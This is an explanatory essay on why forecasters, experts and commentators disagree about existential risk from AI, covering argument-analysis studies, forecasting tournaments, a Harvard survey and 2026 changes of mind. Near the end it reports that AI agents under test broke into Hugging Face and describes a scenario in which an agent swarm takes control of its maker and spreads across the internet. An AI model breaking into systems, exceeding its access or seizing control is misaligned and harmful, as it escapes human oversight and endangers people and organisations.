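The study found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, excluded pairs from the same person, and had the models compare the remaining 9,182. In 7,526 pairs (82%), no one could consistently hold both conclusions. The models then looked for the "root" disagreements in these pairs, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

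Guests state many more facts than forecasts, so one might expect them to disagree about facts more often. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all premises:

| Type | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

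The optimists and pessimists mostly wanted similar things but disagreed about what would happen. Causal beliefs and forecasts together account for about two thirds of their root disagreements, values for only about a ninth, and definitions for the rest.

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are an extreme example. Field gives LeCun's estimate of the risk as effectively zero and Yampolskiy's as 99%. Both think human extinction would be unacceptable, and they mostly agree about what AI can do now. In his interview, LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually and that new ideas spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He also argued that if someone uses AI to manipulate people, those people's own AI assistants will block it, much as a filter blocks spam, and that people have always found countermeasures to dangerous inventions.

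Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, while the system kept changing itself. People can fix an ordinary computer failure and carry on, but they could not recover from extinction.

The models found three root disagreements between them:

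1. Will AI improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast)
2. Can many well-behaved AI systems make a dangerous failure recoverable? (causal)
3. Does the history of successful countermeasures apply to a disaster that nobody can recover from? (factual)

The third is a dispute about base rates, like the one between the superforecasters and their opponents. LeCun thinks past technologies are a good guide to AI, while Yampolskiy thinks a danger that allows no second attempt belongs in a different category. They could agree about every past invention and still disagree about whether AI is similar, so it's odd to call this a factual disagreement.

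Yampolskiy's conclusion, as summarised in the models, is also weaker than his 99% estimate. He argues that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. LeCun could accept that and still think the risk is tiny, just as someone can think flying is safe without a guarantee that a plane will never crash. To conclude that disaster is nearly certain, Yampolskiy needs further premises about how often failures will occur and how bad they will be.

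The study also gives some evidence that pessimists' arguments are only slightly longer than optimists', at least in interviews. Across all the subjects that guests discussed, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones 5.47, a small but statistically reliable difference.

Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method misses values because people rarely state them. They reply that the models recover unstated premises, and that values mattered more in another debate they studied, about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes such companions, argued that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her results, but he preferred real human contact and doubted that an artificial friend could provide the same good. This shows that the method can detect disagreements about values, though the companion debate was so small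 that values may have mattered more there only by chance.

They also say that the 2023 adversarial collaboration reached the same conclusion, but its support for that conclusion is limited. Its organisers asked for probabilities, which leave little room for disagreement about how bad an event would be. Rosenberg and colleagues also emphasised disagreements about what counts as good evidence. Those aren't moral disagreements, but research on AI might not settle them either.

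The podcast sample may underrepresent people who care mainly about AI's present harms, because one host chose the guests and most of them came to talk about science and technology. A dispute between LeCun and a critic such as Timnit Gebru might have more to do with values. The 7,526 pairs come from fewer than 200 conclusions, so each conclusion appears in dozens of pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated their margins of error, and the main result still held.

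Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments that the models had extracted. They found nothing invented, and both accepted 196 of the arguments without reservation. But the main result also depends on how the models classified the disagreements, which is harder than extracting arguments. For example, whether AI will improve gradually is a question about the future, but people's forecasts depend on their causal beliefs about what drives progress. The finding that values play a small part is therefore more reliable than the exact division between forecasts and causes.

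## Why debate and forecasting records have not settled the matter

People who disagree about the future can try to persuade each other, or they can compare their forecasts with what happens. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament combined the two, but so far neither has brought worried and sceptical people much closer together on AI. Philip Tetlock, who helped to design the tournament, met a similar problem in the 1980s, when highly respected analysts disagreed so fundamentally about how the Cold War was going that it raised the question of what made them experts (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

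### Four months of paid persuasion

According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers hoped that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce good shared predictions. They also offered participants money for persuading others. The institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Ideal reasoners would normally move at least a little towards a careful, well-informed person whose estimate was very different from theirs, because the difference is some evidence that they have made a mistake. Karger and colleagues suggest that the participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because nobody was going to embarrass them by proving a forecast about 2100 wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme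 forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

The first of these findings has a more charitable explanation. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away should give a high estimate for 2100 and an ordinary one for 2024. The lack of feedback also affects both sides, since nobody will correct a superforecaster whose estimate for 2100 is too low. The worried participants' mistake about other people's views is harder to excuse. They may have made it because they spent a lot of time with others who shared their concern. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the tournament's report quoted in a comment on the announcement.

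Several participants blamed the format in other comments there. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten most of their reasoning. They felt no connection with their team, a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had often changed their mind in conversation but couldn't remember ever doing so in a written comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. This person thought flagging effort played some part, but less than the tendency of experts to overrate risks and of superforecasters to underrate them.

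A better format probably wouldn't have closed the gap. The 2023 adversarial collaboration was much smaller and its participants talked by video, but they hardly changed their opinions either.

One reader of the announcement thought personality might matter more than format. Joining a long tournament about the end of the world is a stranger choice for an academic than for a superforecaster, so the experts who took part may have been unusually open to strange ideas. If so, arguments would have had little effect on the difference between the groups. This is only a guess, but the reader suggested checking it by giving the participants a personality test.

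### The Harvard audience

Arguments about AI risk do change some people's minds. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised common counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how their estimates of the risk changed:

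| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, although most people didn't change their answer.

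The simplest explanation is that people change their minds when an argument is new to them, and those who already knew the case had already taken it into account. The tournament's experts and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were in a similar position, since most had already thought about the arguments or had just spent weeks reading them. Only two of the ten self-described experts at Harvard changed their answers, so the group's average fall could easily be chance.

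Before the event, people who knew the subject well were about as worried as newcomers. Afterwards the newcomers were more worried. They may have learned something important, or they may have heard a good case without knowing the best replies to it. The study had no comparison group, so its results fit either explanation. A persuasive sceptic might have moved the same audience the other way. Some people may also have felt they ought to report more concern after the talk, even in an anonymous survey. Soares wrote the study with Kestin, so he helped measure the effect of his own talk.

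The audience was also very sympathetic from the start. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 in earlier surveys with the same wording. The event also raised the share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate from 17% to 28% in about an hour, even though specialists have disagreed on the question for years.

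### The first 38 results

A scoring system rewards people who give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results that came true:

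| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
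| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by much more. Both also overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and experts 60 times as much.

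The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

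Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but even that didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. This seriously limits the scores' use for judging forecasts of catastrophe, because someone who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen scores well in almost every year but is wrong in the year a catastrophe happens.

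The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but so far the two are almost unrelated. Skill at short-range forecasting may have nothing to do with judging long-range risk, or 38 questions on such varied subjects may be a poor test. A good forecast of the price of hydrogen is little evidence of good judgement about AI. Accuracy on the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but there are only four of them.

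Waiting for the long-range questions to resolve might not settle the matter either. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and a worried forecaster puts it at 20%. If no catastrophe happens, the sceptic will have given that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the worried forecaster 80%, so the evidence will favour the sceptic by 99.88 ÷ 80, or about 1.25 to 1. Someone who had considered the two equally credible should then give the sceptic's view a probability of about 56%. A catastrophe would favour the worried forecaster by about 167 to 1, but there might be nobody left to use that evidence.

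### Whether the AI misses count against low estimates

One reason to count these results is that the experts gave them higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, by a factor of 3.7 for the Olympiad result and between 2.2 and 3.5 for the other three. The rapid improvement of AI models drove all four results, so they aren't independent, and we can't multiply the ratios to get about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. If we treat the results as a single surprise, they still favour that view by a factor of perhaps two to four.

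The errors also fit the main objection that people worried about AI had raised to forecasting from base rates, which is that it fails for AI. It did fail on the four AI questions. A superforecaster who gave a low estimate of extinction risk because powerful AI seemed far away now has good reason to raise it.

The experts were also wrong. They gave each of the four results less than a 50% chance, so their record on AI is better than the superforecasters' but still not good. Their errors about hydrogen and carbon capture suggest that specialists may simply expect fast progress in whatever field they study. This made them too optimistic about climate technology, but AI progressed so fast that even the specialists underestimated it.

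A more basic objection is that the questions tested forecasts of what AI can do, and a system that wins a gold medal in mathematics may be no more inclined to kill anyone than one that loses. How much the misses matter therefore depends on why a person's estimate was low. Take two invented forecasters who both put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%:

| | Chance of very powerful AI by 2100 | Chance that it causes extinction | Total risk |
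|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, in 2022 | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Dana, after the misses | 80% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Emil, in 2022 | 90% | 0.44% | 0.4% |
| Emil, after the misses | 98% | 0.44% | 0.43% |

Dana doubted that such AI would come soon, so the results should make her four times as worried. Emil already expected it and thought people would handle it safely, so the same results barely affect him. The tournament probably included people like both of them. The median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration was closer to Emil, and as sure as he was that such AI would come this century. The example leaves out that faster progress may give people less time to make AI safe, which could worry even Emil.

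The misses are therefore good evidence against confident predictions of slow progress, but much weaker evidence against low estimates of the risk. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did, but this will again be evidence mainly about the speed of progress.

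### Changes of mind in 2026

Events have changed opinions about AI more visibly than debate has. The Forecasting Research Institute based LEAP's repeated question about AI's importance on a scale from the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is the technology of a decade, level 8 that of a century and level 9 that of a millennium. These are the average levels that people who answered both times expected by 2040:

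| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 levels to 0.17. The groups were already close on this question, though, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer between the two surveys. Another 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one.

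On some measures the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. One question used METR's time horizon, which measures the software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

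Even these forecasts may have been too low. Both groups expected the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about three and a half hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open and with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a much larger change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. One reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Another was that AI models had gone from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems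 in 88 hours this autumn.

Patel considers an objection from Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful new questions in mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs such questions less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI company mostly wants a method that trains better models, and it can find one by testing a huge number of ideas.

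Many readers were unconvinced. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses a comment from someone who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like this progress. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness in ordinary jobs, and he had been arguing this himself for a year and a half. He changed his mind about how soon AI research would overcome such limits, so he and the commenter could both be right about what AI can do in an office today.

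Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he debates this with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research with a fixed supply of computing power. Kokotajlo thinks there is a better than even chance that this speedup produces AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at 10% to 20% because he thinks the evidence for such a long chain of improvements is still too weak.

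Public changes of mind are a biased sample, since people who keep their old view seldom write an essay about it. These changes may also reflect earlier mistakes more than new evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that anyone who had followed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying should have expected METR's result and changed their forecast months earlier. He also worries that some people are now overreacting. He thinks AI that can take over AI research in 2027 is a realistic possibility, but less than 50% likely.

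### Faster and more dangerous are different claims

Almost all these changes concern speed. Patel opened the discussion with Erdil by saying that Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him. He thinks people will probably lose control of AI in that time unless AI companies slow down substantially, but losing control need not mean that everyone dies. Mowshowitz lists six things people mean when they say how much time is left, ranging from the arrival of AI with some particular ability, through the point after which human decisions no longer matter, to the death of every person.

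The disagreement about how fast AI will progress is also too small to explain the disagreement about risk. Kokotajlo's probability of superhuman AI before 2029 is at least two and a half times Erdil's. If they thought such AI equally dangerous, their estimates of the danger by that date would differ by about the same factor. In the LEAP survey, experts' median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Multiplying a sceptic's estimate of 0.12% by five gives 0.6%, still far below the worried side's 20%.

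Superforecasters are the clearest example of people expecting faster AI without becoming pessimistic. They raised their expectations more than the experts did, yet 70% of them told the LEAP panel that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. A positive answer doesn't rule out concern about catastrophe, because someone can think AI will probably be good and still give disaster a 5% chance.

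Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the American government's AI Safety Institute who recently joined OpenAI's board, is worried about both how fast AI is advancing and how dangerous it could be. In Patel's (2026) interview *Paul Christiano*, he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. As for the danger, he gives a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He is concerned partly because he thinks no single current safety method has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

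In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) observes that almost every conversation he hears about AI safety centers on whether AI will soon start to improve itself very quickly, and he doubts that this is the right question. Evidence about danger would have to come from other sources, mainly from how AI systems behave when they have the chance to do harm.

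Some evidence of that kind exists, but people interpret it differently. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes Christiano's scenario as a much larger version of that break-in, in which a swarm of agents takes control of the company that built them and then spreads across the internet. Others point out that today's AI models are mostly pleasant and helpful. Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed how much this matters once AI systems greatly outnumber and outthink people, and Patel calls that question another important crux between them. More forecasts of how soon such systems will arrive won't answer it.
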